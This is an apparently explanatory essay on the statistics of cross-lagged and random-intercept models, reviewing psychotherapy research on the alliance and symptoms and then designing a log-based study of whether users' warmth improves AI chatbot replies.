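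Detrending removes each person's steady change by fitting a line through their scores over time and analyzing only the departures from it. In the example, every score falls exactly on its line, so the departures are all zero and the analysis finds no effect. That result is correct if the new partner caused both trends, but it misses a real effect if the alliance caused the recovery.

Detrending changed the estimated effect in the Swedish data more than any other choice. It reduced the effect by 64% in the basic model and by 70% in the structural equation model. Symptoms fell by an average of 0.6 points per session, and the rate varied considerably between patients, so there were substantial trends to remove.

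Falkenström and colleagues accept that there is a good case for detrending when something outside the analysis may have caused the trends, because detrending protects against such influences. For example, some patients recover without treatment because friends help or their circumstances improve. A stable trait such as openness could also affect both how someone feels on average and how fast they improve, and centring removes only its effect on the average.

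They argue that detrending doesn't make sense as the main analysis of the Swedish data, because therapy is supposed to produce trends. If a better alliance reduces symptoms and milder symptoms improve the alliance, successful patients will show a rising alliance and falling symptoms, while unsuccessful ones will show the reverse. Removing those trends also removes much of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

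An untreated control group would show how much patients improve on their own, and the researchers could then remove only that much change from the data. But withholding an effective treatment is often unethical, and patients without a therapist have no alliance to measure. Simulations can't settle the question either, because whoever creates the artificial data must decide what causes the trends, and the model built on the same assumption will perform best.

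Falkenström and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the ordinary estimate first, then detrending to check whether an effect remains. Here, even the smallest estimate, −0.39, had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero (−0.65 to −0.12), so steady recovery from outside causes is unlikely to explain the whole association. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on what produced the trends. If alliance and symptoms influenced each other, −1.3 is the better estimate, but if outside causes produced the trends, the effect is closer to −0.4.

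### Confounders that come and go

Centring removes stable differences between patients and detrending removes steady trends, but neither removes a confounder that rises and falls during the study. A month of trouble at work, for example, could worsen a patient's symptoms and make the patient harder to get on with, affecting both scores for several sessions.

Adjusting for past symptoms may not solve this if the questionnaire is imperfect, just as adjusting for mislabelled first answers left most of the false effect in the easy-and-hard-task example. Suppose two scores don't affect each other, but both depend on a hidden level of stress, which accounts for half the variation in each. The rest is random noise. The scores then have a correlation of 0.5 within the same week. If stress has a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next, each score has a correlation of 0.25 with both its own value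 and the other score's value the following week. A cross-lagged analysis of these deviations would find a standardised effect of (0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.17, in both directions, which exceeds the benchmark for a large effect.

Sorjonen and Melin (2025), in *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, raised this objection to a study that measured 874 Norwegian children every two years from ages 6 to 14. In the study's random-intercept model, psychiatric symptoms and problems with executive functions, the mental skills used for planning and self-control, appeared to make each other worse. Sorjonen and Melin didn't have the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations. A model with shared, changing states and no effect in either direction fitted the simulated data adequately, though not as well as the original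 model.

They also ran the analysis backwards in time. They explain the logic with glasses of water. If several glasses end up weighing the same, those that received more water must have been lighter at the start. Likewise, if executive problems increase depression, then among children who end up equally depressed, those with more executive problems should have started out less depressed. The backward effect should therefore have been negative. In the simulated data, the forward effect was 0.15, but the backward effect was also positive, at 0.13.

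The backward test isn't decisive, because a real effect can fail it. Suppose executive problems and depression have a correlation of 0.3 at the start, depression has a carryover of 0.3, and executive problems have a true effect of 0.15 on later depression. The backward analysis would still give a positive figure, about 0.23, because the initial correlation outweighs the effect. Sorjonen and Melin's stronger argument is therefore their model with shared states, which shows that the correlations could have arisen without either problem causing the other. A random-intercept model can't rule that out. It would have the same limitation in a study of rapport if some passing influence affected both the relationship and the outcome.

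### Effects faster than the measurements

Lagged models can also get the timing wrong. Suppose a better alliance improves symptoms within the same week and has no direct effect on the week after. If both scores refer to that week, we can write

s_t = ρs_{t−1} + ca_t + u_t

where c is the immediate effect. If the alliance also carries over from week to week, so that a_t = φa_{t−1} + v_t, we can substitute this into the first equation:

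s_t = ρs_{t−1} + cφa_{t−1} + (u_t + cv_t)

Last week's alliance now appears to have an effect of cφ on this week's symptoms. With an immediate effect of c = −0.8 and a carryover of φ = 0.5, a lagged model would give an estimate of −0.4, even though last week's alliance matters only because it predicts this week's alliance. The rest of the immediate effect ends up in the error, as an unexplained correlation between the two scores.

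In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) conclude that it can't. They present six models for two variables measured on three occasions. One has only lagged effects between the variables, another has only same-occasion effects in both directions, and the rest combine both kinds in different ways. All six have the same number of parameters and fit any dataset equally well, even with random intercepts added, so the data can't show which is right.

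The direction of an effect can also be hard to recover. Muthén and Asparouhov simulated data on 1,000 people measured five times, in which self-esteem reduced depression on the same occasion by 0.43 and depression had no immediate effect on self-esteem. They then fitted one model with the correct direction and another with it reversed. The two fitted equally well, but the reversed model showed clear effects that didn't exist, and three of its four estimates were larger than those for the real effect.

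A model that allowed same-occasion effects in both directions did recover the truth, with average estimates of −0.43 for the real effect and zero for the other. For this to work, the analyst has to assume that the same-occasion effects stay constant over time, and the carryover has to vary enough to tell the two directions apart. The model also needs a large sample. In a similar simulation with 500 people, one method of calculating confidence intervals detected the real effect only 56% of the time. Muthén and Asparouhov conclude that researchers can often find support for the direction of an effect, but that its timing is harder to establish and may require data collected differently.

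The Swedish study avoided some of this ambiguity through the order of its questionnaires. An alliance rating given after a session can't have changed a symptom score recorded before it, so Falkenström and colleagues could treat the link as running from symptoms to alliance. They still couldn't see what happened between sessions. A benefit that appeared within an hour and lasted all week would look the same as one that built up over several days, and one that faded before the next questionnaire might not appear at all. Dormann and Griffin (2015) offer formulas for choosing the interval between measurements, but once the study is over, no analysis can recover changes that appeared and faded between measurements.

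## What did psychotherapy research find about the direction of cause?

Patients who have a better working alliance with their therapist tend to have better outcomes. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation has changed little as evidence has accumulated. It was between 0.21 and 0.29 in earlier reviews, and 0.275 across 23 studies of online therapy.

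Critics replied that improvement might cause the good alliance. *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy* (Beierl, Murray and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by DeRubeis and Feeley in which observers rated the alliance in an early session of treatment for depression. The ratings didn't predict how much symptoms changed afterwards, but a fall in symptoms did predict a better alliance later. Many other studies had averaged alliance ratings over the whole therapy, mixing ratings from before the improvement with ratings from after it.

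Early improvement could also be a confounder, if it makes patients fonder of their therapist and also makes a good final result more likely. Patients who improve early do tend to finish in a better state. A review cited in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) put the correlation at 0.40. If early improvement were the only link between alliance and outcome, their correlation would equal 0.40 times the correlation between early improvement and alliance. For the result to reach 0.278, early improvement and alliance would have to correlate at about 0.7, which is very high for two questionnaires about different things. Early improvement is therefore more likely to explain part of the link than all of it.

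### Seventeen datasets under one model

Several teams had already followed alliance and symptoms from session to session, but they used different models and units, so nobody could combine their results. Flückiger and colleagues asked the teams to share their raw data or run the same code on it. They obtained 17 datasets from nine countries, covering 5,350 patients over the first seven sessions of therapy, with an average of about five sessions per patient. They excluded one other dataset because its estimates were up to eight standard deviations from the average.

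They measured each score as a distance from the patient's own mean, in units of the patient's own standard deviation. Their equation for symptoms was the lagged one from the Swedish example, where β is the effect of the alliance and ρ is the carryover in symptoms. Their equation for the alliance used symptoms from before the same session:

A_t = κ + φA_{t−1} + γS_t + v_t

The table gives the averages for β and γ across the 17 datasets. Patients provided both ratings.

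| Path | Usual time between the ratings | Without adjusting for the outcome's past | After adjusting | 95% confidence interval after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance → symptoms (β) | One week | −0.072 | −0.065 | −0.092 to −0.038 |
| Symptoms → alliance (γ) | 50 minutes | −0.194 | −0.148 | −0.215 to −0.081 |

As expected, a better alliance than usual preceded milder symptoms, and worse symptoms than usual preceded a poorer alliance. The intervals for both effects exclude zero. The alliance effect is small in practice. For a patient whose symptom score typically varies by 4 points, an alliance one standard deviation above its usual level would predict a score about a quarter of a point lower at the next session. Adjusting for earlier symptoms removed only a tenth of this effect, so the patient's state before the session explains little of it.

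The link from alliance to later symptoms was stronger in patients who generally rated the alliance highly. The implied effect was about −0.09 for a patient one standard deviation above average and −0.04 for one the same distance below. The researchers found no detectable difference between types of therapy, although results varied between datasets more than chance would explain. They describe the pattern as an upward spiral, in which a better alliance reduces symptoms and milder symptoms improve the alliance.

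### Comparing a week with 50 minutes

In the table, the estimated effect of symptoms on the alliance (γ) is more than twice as large as that of the alliance on symptoms (β), but the two cover different lengths of time. Patients usually reported their symptoms at the start of a session and rated the alliance at the end, so γ covers about 50 minutes, while β covers the week until the next session, when many other things can happen. A patient who arrives in a bad mood may also answer both questionnaires gloomily that day, which would inflate γ much more than β. Flückiger and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two.

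A rough calculation shows how much the gap in timing matters. Symptoms before one session can still affect the alliance rating a week later, because either the symptoms or the damage to the alliance can persist. Flückiger and colleagues estimated a carryover of 0.082 for symptoms and 0.044 for alliance, which leaves an effect after a week of about −0.148 × (0.082 + 0.044), or −0.02. That is weaker than the alliance's effect of −0.065. If both carryovers were really 0.3, the remaining effect would be −0.148 × 0.6, or −0.09, which is stronger. We therefore can't tell from the meta-analysis which direction matters more.

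The timing of a rating may affect it too. In a study of therapy for panic disorder, Weiss, Kivity and Huppert measured the alliance before and after each session and found that it rose during sessions and fell between them. A rating taken at the end of a session may therefore include some goodwill that fades by the following week.

### Bias from short series

The carryovers of 0.082 and 0.044 are suspiciously low. The models centred each patient's scores over about five sessions and then predicted the outcome from its own past, so dynamic panel bias probably pulled the estimates down. With no true carryover, the estimates would have been about −0.25, so even 0.082 suggests that symptoms persist considerably from one session to the next. For that estimate, the approximate bias formula implies a true carryover of about 0.44. This figure is rough because the models also allowed the errors in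 neighbouring sessions to be related, which can absorb some of the carryover.

The bias's effect on the alliance estimate is harder to work out because it combines two opposing errors. If the model underestimates carryover, it leaves some of the influence of earlier symptoms unexplained. Patients with worse symptoms give lower alliance ratings, so the model attributes part of that influence to the alliance and overestimates the alliance's effect. But a bad week also lowers the next alliance rating, and with it the patient's average. Earlier ratings then look higher by comparison, as if a good alliance had preceded worse symptoms, which makes the alliance's effect look too small.

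In the Swedish data, Falkenström and colleagues found a larger alliance effect from a structural equation model than from the centred model with past symptoms added, so the 2020 estimate could be too low. Falkenström, Solomonov and Rubel (2022), two of whom contributed to the meta-analysis, tested simpler models in *How to model and interpret cross-lagged effects in psychotherapy mechanisms of change research*. They simulated therapy data and analysed them with three common multilevel models that ignore carryover in scores and two-way influence. When the data contained either, the estimates were severely biased, and some were statistically significant in the wrong direction. The models worked well only when the data contained neither, which they consider unrealistic for therapy.

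Carryover also matters for judging whether a small effect is important. Falkenström recommends reporting the long-run effect, the change that a lasting improvement in the alliance would eventually produce. In the simplest case this is β/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the carryover. If β is −0.065, the long-run effect is −0.07 with a carryover of 0.082 and −0.12 with a carryover of 0.44. Feedback from symptoms to the alliance would make it slightly larger.

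### Results that changed with the model or the rater

The 2020 equations had no term for session number, so they didn't remove steady trends. Trends are likely to matter most early in therapy, because many patients improve quickly while getting to know their therapist. *Reevaluating the Alliance–Outcome Relationship in the Early Sessions of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* tested this with 191 depressed patients from two studies. Its main model showed effects in both directions, but neither was statistically significant after detrending. The researchers concluded that the alliance plays "at most a small role" in this kind of therapy. They also noted that most of the variation in alliance ratings was between patients, so any one patient's rating didn't change much.

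The result gives some reason to doubt the upward spiral, but it isn't strong evidence that the alliance has no effect. If each of the 191 patients contributed four pairs of sessions, a study of this size would detect an effect of −0.065 less than half the time. Detrending can also remove part of a real effect, though the much larger Swedish study still found a clear link after detrending. In the depression study, the effect of symptoms on the alliance disappeared too, so the study doesn't favour reverse causation over the popular view.

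The answer can also depend on who rates the alliance. Beierl and colleagues studied 230 people receiving cognitive therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients and therapists separately rated the alliance after sessions 1, 3 and 5, and patients reported their symptoms over the following week.

| Who rated the alliance | Alliance → later symptoms | Symptoms → later alliance |
|---|---|---|
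| Patient | −0.06 (p = 0.142) | −0.05 (p = 0.173) |
| Therapist | −0.13 (p = 0.001) | −0.12 (p = 0.001) |

The therapists' ratings showed clear effects in both directions, while the patients' ratings showed no statistically significant ones. The difference between the therapist-rated and patient-rated alliance effects is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that only the therapist's view matters.

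Unlike the meta-analysis result, the therapists' result can't be explained by a patient's gloomy mood while filling in forms alone, because therapists rated the alliance and patients rated the symptoms. But the model had no random intercepts, so it mixed changes within patients with stable differences between them. A therapist may quickly recognise which patients will be easy to treat and rate those relationships highly. If those patients then recovered, the ratings would predict recovery without having caused it.

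Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, found signs that alliance ratings partly reflect the outlook of the person giving them. In the study, 54 clients in the Philippines and their therapists each rated the alliance, the quality of the session and the client's progress. When clients or therapists rated the alliance higher than usual, they also rated the next session higher. Therapists who rated the alliance higher than usual also later judged the client's problems to be less severe. But neither person's alliance rating significantly predicted the other's later judgments. The study had fewer than 300 usable pairs of sessions for each outcome, so it could have missed modest effects. Still, when one person supplies both scores, a link between them may reflect that person's optimism.

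### Longer gaps, and alliance without a therapist

*Intraindividual dynamics between alliance and symptom severity in long-term psychotherapy* avoids the problem of unequal gaps by using a continuous-time model, which treats alliance and symptoms as always changing and can calculate the effect of one on the other over any interval. The researchers followed 650 patients at a German clinic, who had 41 sessions on average and completed both questionnaires every fifth session. Alliance and symptoms each affected the other, and both effects were strongest over about 40 sessions, at −0.47 for symptoms on the alliance and −0.19 for the alliance on symptoms.

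Small effects can build up if both scores are persistent, which may be why these figures look much larger than those from the meta-analysis. Suppose that over five sessions, alliance and symptoms each have a carryover of 0.88, and the alliance has an effect of −0.06 on symptoms. If symptoms don't affect the alliance in turn, the effect after n such periods is n × 0.88^(n−1) × (−0.06). It peaks at about −0.2 after eight periods, or 40 sessions.

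This study compares both directions over the same interval, so it provides better evidence than the meta-analysis does that symptoms have the stronger influence. But 40 sessions was almost the whole of treatment for the average patient. Over that long a period, a lagged effect is hard to tell apart from a slow recovery that improves both scores.

*The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2022 review, reports that most studies found a link between the alliance and later improvement. Two recent studies with especially frequent ratings found that the alliance did not influence the decrease in symptoms. In three others, two of which shared patients, the link was fully explained by how well patients carried out exposure exercises, in which they face what they fear. If that is right, the relationship helps by getting patients to do the exercises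 well, much as a friendly mood may lead a user to write a more detailed request.

A bond can predict improvement even without a therapist. *Evidence for Bidirectional, Cross-Lagged Associations Between Alliance and Psychological Distress* followed 302 people using a four-week meditation program on their phones without human guidance. Their sense of alliance and their distress predicted each other over time. There was no therapist to try harder for users who felt a stronger bond, so any benefit must have come through the users themselves, perhaps because they practised more or expected to improve. A passing influence on both scores, such as a less stressful week, could also have produced the pattern.

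### Tone in messaging therapy

*The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* is the closest therapy parallel to a study of chat logs, since it used messages in place of alliance ratings. It covers 6,229 clients of Talkspace, an online therapy service, and about 1.2 million messages between them and their therapists from 2016 to 2019. Clients answered questionnaires about depression and anxiety roughly every three weeks. The researchers used 13 automated tools to score how positive or negative each message was, then averaged the scores over each three-week period. They developed the analysis on 3,729 clients and repeated it on the other 2,500.

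Clients who generally wrote more positively had milder symptoms, with standardised effects between −0.18 and −0.40 depending on the tool. When the researchers compared each client with their own average, the effects were much weaker, at −0.09 or closer to zero. An analysis that didn't separate these two comparisons would have greatly overstated how well a client's tone tracked changes in their symptoms.

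One result reversed when clients were compared with themselves over time instead of with other clients. With LIWC, a tool that counts positive and negative words, clients whose therapists wrote much more positively than they did had worse symptoms than other clients. But when the gap was wider than usual for a particular client, that client's symptoms were milder than usual. The difference between clients is probably because people with severe symptoms write more negatively, which makes almost any therapist seem cheerful by comparison. Another tool, VADER, gave the opposite within-client result.

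The researchers fitted a random-intercept cross-lagged model to test which came first. Each cell in the table gives the estimate from the larger group of clients, then the one from the smaller group. A negative number means a more positive tone went with milder symptoms.

| Path | Period 1 to 2 | Period 2 to 3 | Period 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's tone → symptoms | 0.00, −0.01 | −0.08, −0.05 | −0.15, −0.16 |
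| Symptoms → client's tone | 0.03, −0.03 | −0.03, −0.04 | −0.07, −0.04 |
| Therapist's tone → symptoms | 0.00, −0.07 | −0.08, −0.06 | −0.11, −0.16 |
| Symptoms → therapist's tone | 0.05, 0.00 | −0.02, −0.05 | −0.05, −0.06 |

Tone predicted later symptoms more clearly than symptoms predicted later tone, especially between the third and fourth periods. Only one of the 12 estimates for the reverse direction was statistically significant. In the studies of alliance, by contrast, symptoms usually had at least as strong an effect. The table leaves out a fifth period because only 35 clients completed five questionnaires, and the estimates for it were erratic. The researchers hadn't planned the lagged analysis, and chose its final form after comparing several models.

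Even a clear sequence doesn't show that positive messages relieved anyone's symptoms. The researchers think therapists were probably matching their language to the seriousness of the subject. A client who has found a new job may write about happier things, and the therapist will respond in kind. If the job gradually relieves the client's anxiety, the tone of both people's messages will improve before the questionnaire score does. The researchers suggest that therapists might adopt a more optimistic tone, but they also say that only experiments could establish a causal link, so their suggestion goes further than their evidence.

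The three-week averages could also hide reverse causation, because the model doesn't include a direction of effect between changes within the same period. Same-period correlations of between −0.08 and −0.20 appeared in the third and fourth periods.

The tools in this study also measured whether the language was positive, which isn't the same as whether the user was warm. A kind message about a bereavement could score as negative, and a curt message about good news as positive. The researchers checked the tools against human ratings of sentences from film reviews, and some tools performed much better than others. A similar check on therapy messages would be better evidence of whether the scores were accurate here.

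### Attempts to isolate the effect of the alliance

An instrumental variable is something that changes the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that change. Researchers can use one to estimate a causal effect without randomly assigning the cause itself. Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, used this method on a trial of 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis. The trial randomly assigned them to routine care alone or routine care with either cognitive behavioural therapy or supportive counselling.

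The trial assigned patients to therapy at random but couldn't randomize the quality of the alliance. To estimate its effect, the researchers used features that patients had before treatment, such as years of education and how long their psychosis had gone untreated. Suppose that more educated patients form better alliances. They might also recover better without therapy, so comparing them with less educated patients would be misleading. But the trial included educated patients who had no therapy, and subtracting their results shows how much therapy helped educated patients. The model attributes differences in that benefit between patient groups to alliance and the number of sessions.

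Goldsmith and colleagues found that the effect of therapy depended heavily on the alliance. At the best possible alliance score, 7, each additional session lowered the symptom score at 18 months by 2.91 points (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 4.91). At the worst possible score, 0, each session raised it by 7.74 points (1.03 to 14.45). A straight line between these estimates implies that sessions helped only when the alliance score was above about 5.1. Psychiatrists who didn't know which treatment patients had received assessed the symptoms, so the result can't come from patients rating everything in the same mood.

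The researchers call this the first demonstration that the alliance has a causal effect on symptoms. Their conclusion assumes that education and the other features changed the benefit of therapy only through alliance and attendance. That assumption could easily be wrong, since education might also help someone understand and use the techniques. Alliance scores were also missing for 45% of the treated patients, although the researchers report that their findings didn't depend much on how they handled the missing data.

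The estimate of harm is especially doubtful. At 7.74 points per session, the planned eight sessions (six weekly and two later) would raise the symptom score by 62 points, whereas therapy lowered it by about 6 points on average. The estimate comes from a model in which each step down the alliance scale does equal damage, which may not be true at the very bottom.

Another instrumental-variable analysis, of 161 patients in a trial of two therapies for depression, used features of both patients and therapists as instruments. It also supported a causal role for the alliance, but at the level of therapists, where those who generally formed better alliances had patients with better outcomes. This doesn't show that a therapist who improves the alliance with one patient will improve that patient's symptoms. This analysis, too, assumes that the chosen features affect the outcome only through the alliance.

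A more direct test would be to randomly assign therapists to alliance training, then measure both the alliance and patients' symptoms. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a pilot trial published in 2024, gave therapists an eight-week course of structured practice with feedback from peers. Its outcome was patients' ratings of the alliance. It didn't measure whether their symptoms improved, which the researchers call a major limitation, so it can't show whether changing the alliance changes the result of therapy.

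*Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a larger randomised trial at several centres, so it contains no results. The trial would teach therapists who treat depression to deal with ruptures, meaning strains or breakdowns in the alliance, in order to prevent bad outcomes. Even if patients of the trained therapists recover better, the alliance may not be the cause, because therapists who learn to repair a strained relationship may also become better at other parts of therapy.

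## What would the same analysis need in records of conversations with AI?

Conversation logs solve one of the therapy researchers' problems, because they record every message and reply in order. Researchers could score the warmth of each message and the quality of each reply instead of relying on weekly questionnaires. Searches found no published study that follows the same users over time and tests whether their warmth at one turn predicts a better answer. *No Universal Courtesy* notes that the experiment in which politeness declined over a session didn't measure reply quality, and neither did one in which 25 students spoke or typed to ChatGPT.

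### The model, term by term

The data would consist of turns within conversations, and conversations within users. For turn t of conversation c by user i, a suitable equation is

Q_ict = α_i + δ_ic + τ_t + ρQ_ic,t−1 + βW_ict + θX_ict + e_ict

| Term | Meaning | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| α_i | The user's usual answer quality | Stable habits, such as writing careful requests |
| δ_ic | How this conversation differs from the user's others | An easy topic or a better version of the model |
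| τ_t | Average quality at this turn, across all conversations | A general decline as conversations get longer |
| ρQ_ic,t−1 | Quality of the previous answer | Users thanking the model for a good answer and then getting another |
| θX_ict | Detail and difficulty of the request, and relevant history | Warm messages that are also clearer or easier to answer |
| βW_ict | Warmth of the message | Nothing, since β is the effect of interest |
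| e_ict | Everything else | Nothing, but it includes chance in the model's choice of words |

Researchers would fit the equation separately for helpfulness, honesty and sycophancy. A second equation would estimate how users react to good answers, with W_ic,t+1 as the outcome and Q_ict as a predictor.

Centring by user and by conversation splits each message's warmth score into three parts. If a user's messages average 2.0, one of their conversations averages 2.6 and a message in it scores 4.0, the parts are 2.0, 0.6 and 1.4. Each part can have its own coefficient. The first is based on differences between users, the second on differences between one user's conversations, and the third on differences between messages in the same conversation.

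The 0.6 is the closest of these to rapport, but it is also the most open to reverse causation, since a conversation's average includes messages written after good answers. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) describe the same problem in crisis counselling by text in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*. A counsellor may write more positively to a congenial client, who may also be easier to satisfy. In their study, simple comparisons often overstated the effect of counsellors' behaviour on outcomes. The 1.4 is safer, although centring a short conversation and including the previous answer's quality brings back dynamic panel bias.

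The timing between a user's message and the AI's reply is simpler than in therapy, because no week of other events separates them. The delay matters more in the equation for the user's reaction, because the user may answer in seconds or return the next day in a different mood. A continuous-time model can account for these uneven gaps, as *Process-Based psychotherapy personalization* (2023) did for 715 patients with depression.

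### Finding enough repeated users

This analysis needs many users with several conversations each, but public logs often don't show which conversations came from the same user. *RAW* (2026), a study of what follows when models refuse requests, notes that the LMSYS collection has no user identifiers. WildChat, another large public collection, has only scrambled internet addresses, which several people may share. Of the 36,410 conversations in the study's largest WildChat group, 92.9% came from an address that appeared more than once. When the researchers compared only conversations from different addresses, one apparent effect shrank to +1.9, with a confidence interval from −3.5 to +7.3. They attributed the original result to users' persistent habits.

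Treating every turn as independent evidence also produces false findings. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analysed 202 conversations from four users. Of 67 links between turn-level measures that looked statistically significant, 32 were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for similarity between turns in the same conversation. Eight of the remaining 35 changed sign in at least one analysis that left out a single user. Even thousands of turns from so few people provide little evidence about users in general.

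Private logs are larger, but privacy rules can remove the details this analysis needs. Shao and colleagues received only summaries of clusters of Claude conversations, so they couldn't examine how individual conversations developed.

### How a user's traits can reach the reply

A patient's temperament can affect recovery in ways that no record of the therapy captures. A model's reply has fewer possible causes. If the conversation is its only input, two users who send exactly the same text will get replies drawn from the same distribution, however different the users are. Patience or expertise can affect the reply only by changing what someone writes:

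user's traits → text of the conversation → reply

An analyst with the complete text therefore has, in principle, everything needed to remove this kind of confounding. Therapy researchers never have that.

Several other inputs can break the rule. Some assistants store notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, so a long-standing friendly user may get replies based on text missing from the current log. Developers' standing instructions, called system prompts, can differ between products. Results from web searches and other tools change from day to day. Researchers would need to record these inputs or study conversations without them.

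Companies also update their models. If users of a newer model happen to write more warmly, its better answers will look like a benefit of warmth. The change can be large enough to matter. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) found that switching a coding agent to a stronger model changed user satisfaction by 6–8%. The log should therefore record the model's exact version and settings for every reply.

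Even when all the inputs are recorded, a hidden trait of the user can affect how well a reply suits them. Two people might ask the same question about a tax form and get the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other because only one is self-employed. A judge who scores the answer against each person's real circumstances will score identical text differently. Scoring it only against the information in the conversation avoids this, but measures something narrower than how useful the answer is to that person.

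### Why adjusting for the text is still hard

Adjusting for the whole text of a message can't work, because the tone is part of the text. Two messages that match word for word have the same tone, so there is no warm message to compare with a neutral one. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which means that every relevant situation must contain both kinds of message. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) uses polite and rude tone as its example of this problem. The analyst has to separate the tone from the rest of the message and adjust only for the rest.

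That separation is difficult because friendly people also ask for different things. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) identified four styles of user in 30 conversations about cooking, from "Hyperpolite" to "Hyperefficient", and then simulated 18,000 conversations with three open models. Engagement-seeking prompts produced replies up to 90% longer than hyper-efficient prompts did, with 38% more pieces of information but much lower information density. An analyst reading logs could easily attribute to courtesy an effect that came from inviting a longer conversation. The result could also reverse depending on whether the quality score rewarded the amount of information or its density.

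Adding more details about each message doesn't necessarily help. A common method is to estimate a propensity score, here the probability that a message would be warm given its other features, and compare warm and neutral messages with similar scores. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) explains that these scores can become unstable when analysts use the full text, even if warm and neutral messages occur in similar situations. For instance, if the only three messages that mention sourdough all happen to be warm, a flexible model may treat sourdough as a near-perfect sign of warmth. Removing irrelevant words would help, but analysts rarely know in advance which ones they are.

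Sometimes the overlap is missing. Shao and colleagues classed only 5.6% of their conversations as polite and 81.5% as blunt, and warm messages are probably rarer still just after a failure. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, only five of the 1,000 conversations had a warm message after a bad answer on an easy task, so any estimate for that situation would depend on those five. An analyst can restrict the study to situations where both tones are reasonably common, but the result then doesn't apply to being kind to a model that has just failed.

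The closest published design examines how the model's behaviour affects the user's, rather than the reverse. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) tests whether users write richer replies after a model asks curious questions. It compares turns from the same type of model and broad topic, matching them by similarity in earlier user messages, reply length and position in the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that matching can't remove unmeasured confounders.

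A study of warmth could use the same approach, but it should add the quality of the previous answer to the matching variables and drop the conversation's total length. The original study lists total length among the features known beforehand, but it isn't known until the conversation ends. If a good answer leads someone to stop or continue, matching on total length compares conversations partly by what happened after that answer.

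### Users who leave, and thanks that come last

Dropout can create a false effect even if warmth does nothing. For example, a study might have 500 warm users and 500 cold ones, with each group bringing 250 easy tasks that the model answers well 90% of the time and 250 hard ones that it answers well 50% of the time. All the warm users ask a second question of the same difficulty, but 60% of the cold users who get a bad first answer leave. The cold group therefore loses 15 users with easy tasks and 75 with hard ones. The remaining cold users get good second answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 70% for the warm users, so coldness appears to help.

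Comparing users whose first answers were equally good removes the gap here, because only that answer's quality affected who left. Inverse probability of censoring weighting can also correct for it by giving extra weight to users who stayed when similar users left. Only 40% of the cold users stayed after a bad answer, so each of those 60 would count as 1/0.4, or 2.5 people, and together they would represent the original 150. This works only if the log contains the reasons for leaving. It often won't, since people also leave because they have what they need. Others open a new conversation, and Shao and colleagues couldn't track them.

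Tasks also change as people work on them. A programmer may begin with a simple function and finish with an obscure bug, or settle the hard decisions early and end with formatting. The τ_t term removes only the average change across all conversations, so each request needs its own difficulty score from a judge who sees neither the tone nor the reply.

Closing thanks cause a different problem. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, found that users typically said "thank you" in their last message, in conversations from 2023. A reply such as "You're welcome" contains no work to score. Suppose answers to requests are good 70% of the time whatever the tone, but 40 of every 100 warm messages are closing thanks, and a judge marks every reply to them as good. Warm messages will then appear to get good answers 82% of the time. Analysts should exclude messages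 without a request, even though this may remove many of the warmest ones.

### Scoring replies without the user's reaction

Chen and colleagues show why companies are tempted to score answers using the user's reaction. Users rated only about 5% of interactions with their coding agent, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features, including the user's sentiment. Predicted ratings are reasonable for comparing two versions of an agent, but they would make a study of warmth circular because the user's sentiment would affect the score. The actual ratings wouldn't support a within-user analysis either, because only 12.75% of users gave ratings in more than one session, and most of those did so in just two.

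Even a judge who doesn't see the user's reaction may score an answer more generously when it follows a kind message. Researchers could rewrite the user's messages in a neutral tone before the judge sees them. They could also show the judge the same reply after a warm and a neutral version of the request. Any difference in the scores would come from the judge.

### When an earlier answer is both a result and a cause

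For the effect of a single message, adjusting for the previous answer is the right approach. Rapport is harder because it involves warmth over many turns. If a warm opening improves the first answer, that improvement may make the user warmer and also make the second answer better:

W_1 → Q_1 → W_2

Q_1 → Q_2

Q_1 is then a confounder for the second message, so the analyst needs to adjust for it. But the first message also affects the second answer partly through Q_1, so adjusting for it hides some of the benefit. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes a further problem, which arises here if task difficulty also affects both answers. Adjusting for Q_1 then creates a false link between the opening tone and difficulty. A good answer to a neutral opening had no help from warmth, so the task was more likely to be easy.

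Medical researchers faced this problem with the HIV drug zidovudine. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicted both survival and whether the patient would get the drug, and that earlier doses also affected the count.

A two-turn example, with effects invented so that we know the truth, shows how large the errors can be. Half of 1,000 users open warmly, regardless of the task. The first answer is good 80% of the time after a warm opening and 60% after a neutral one. Users write a warm second message 80% of the time after a good answer and 20% after a bad one. The second answer is good 80% of the time if the first was good and 40% if it was bad. A warm second message adds five percentage points to either figure.

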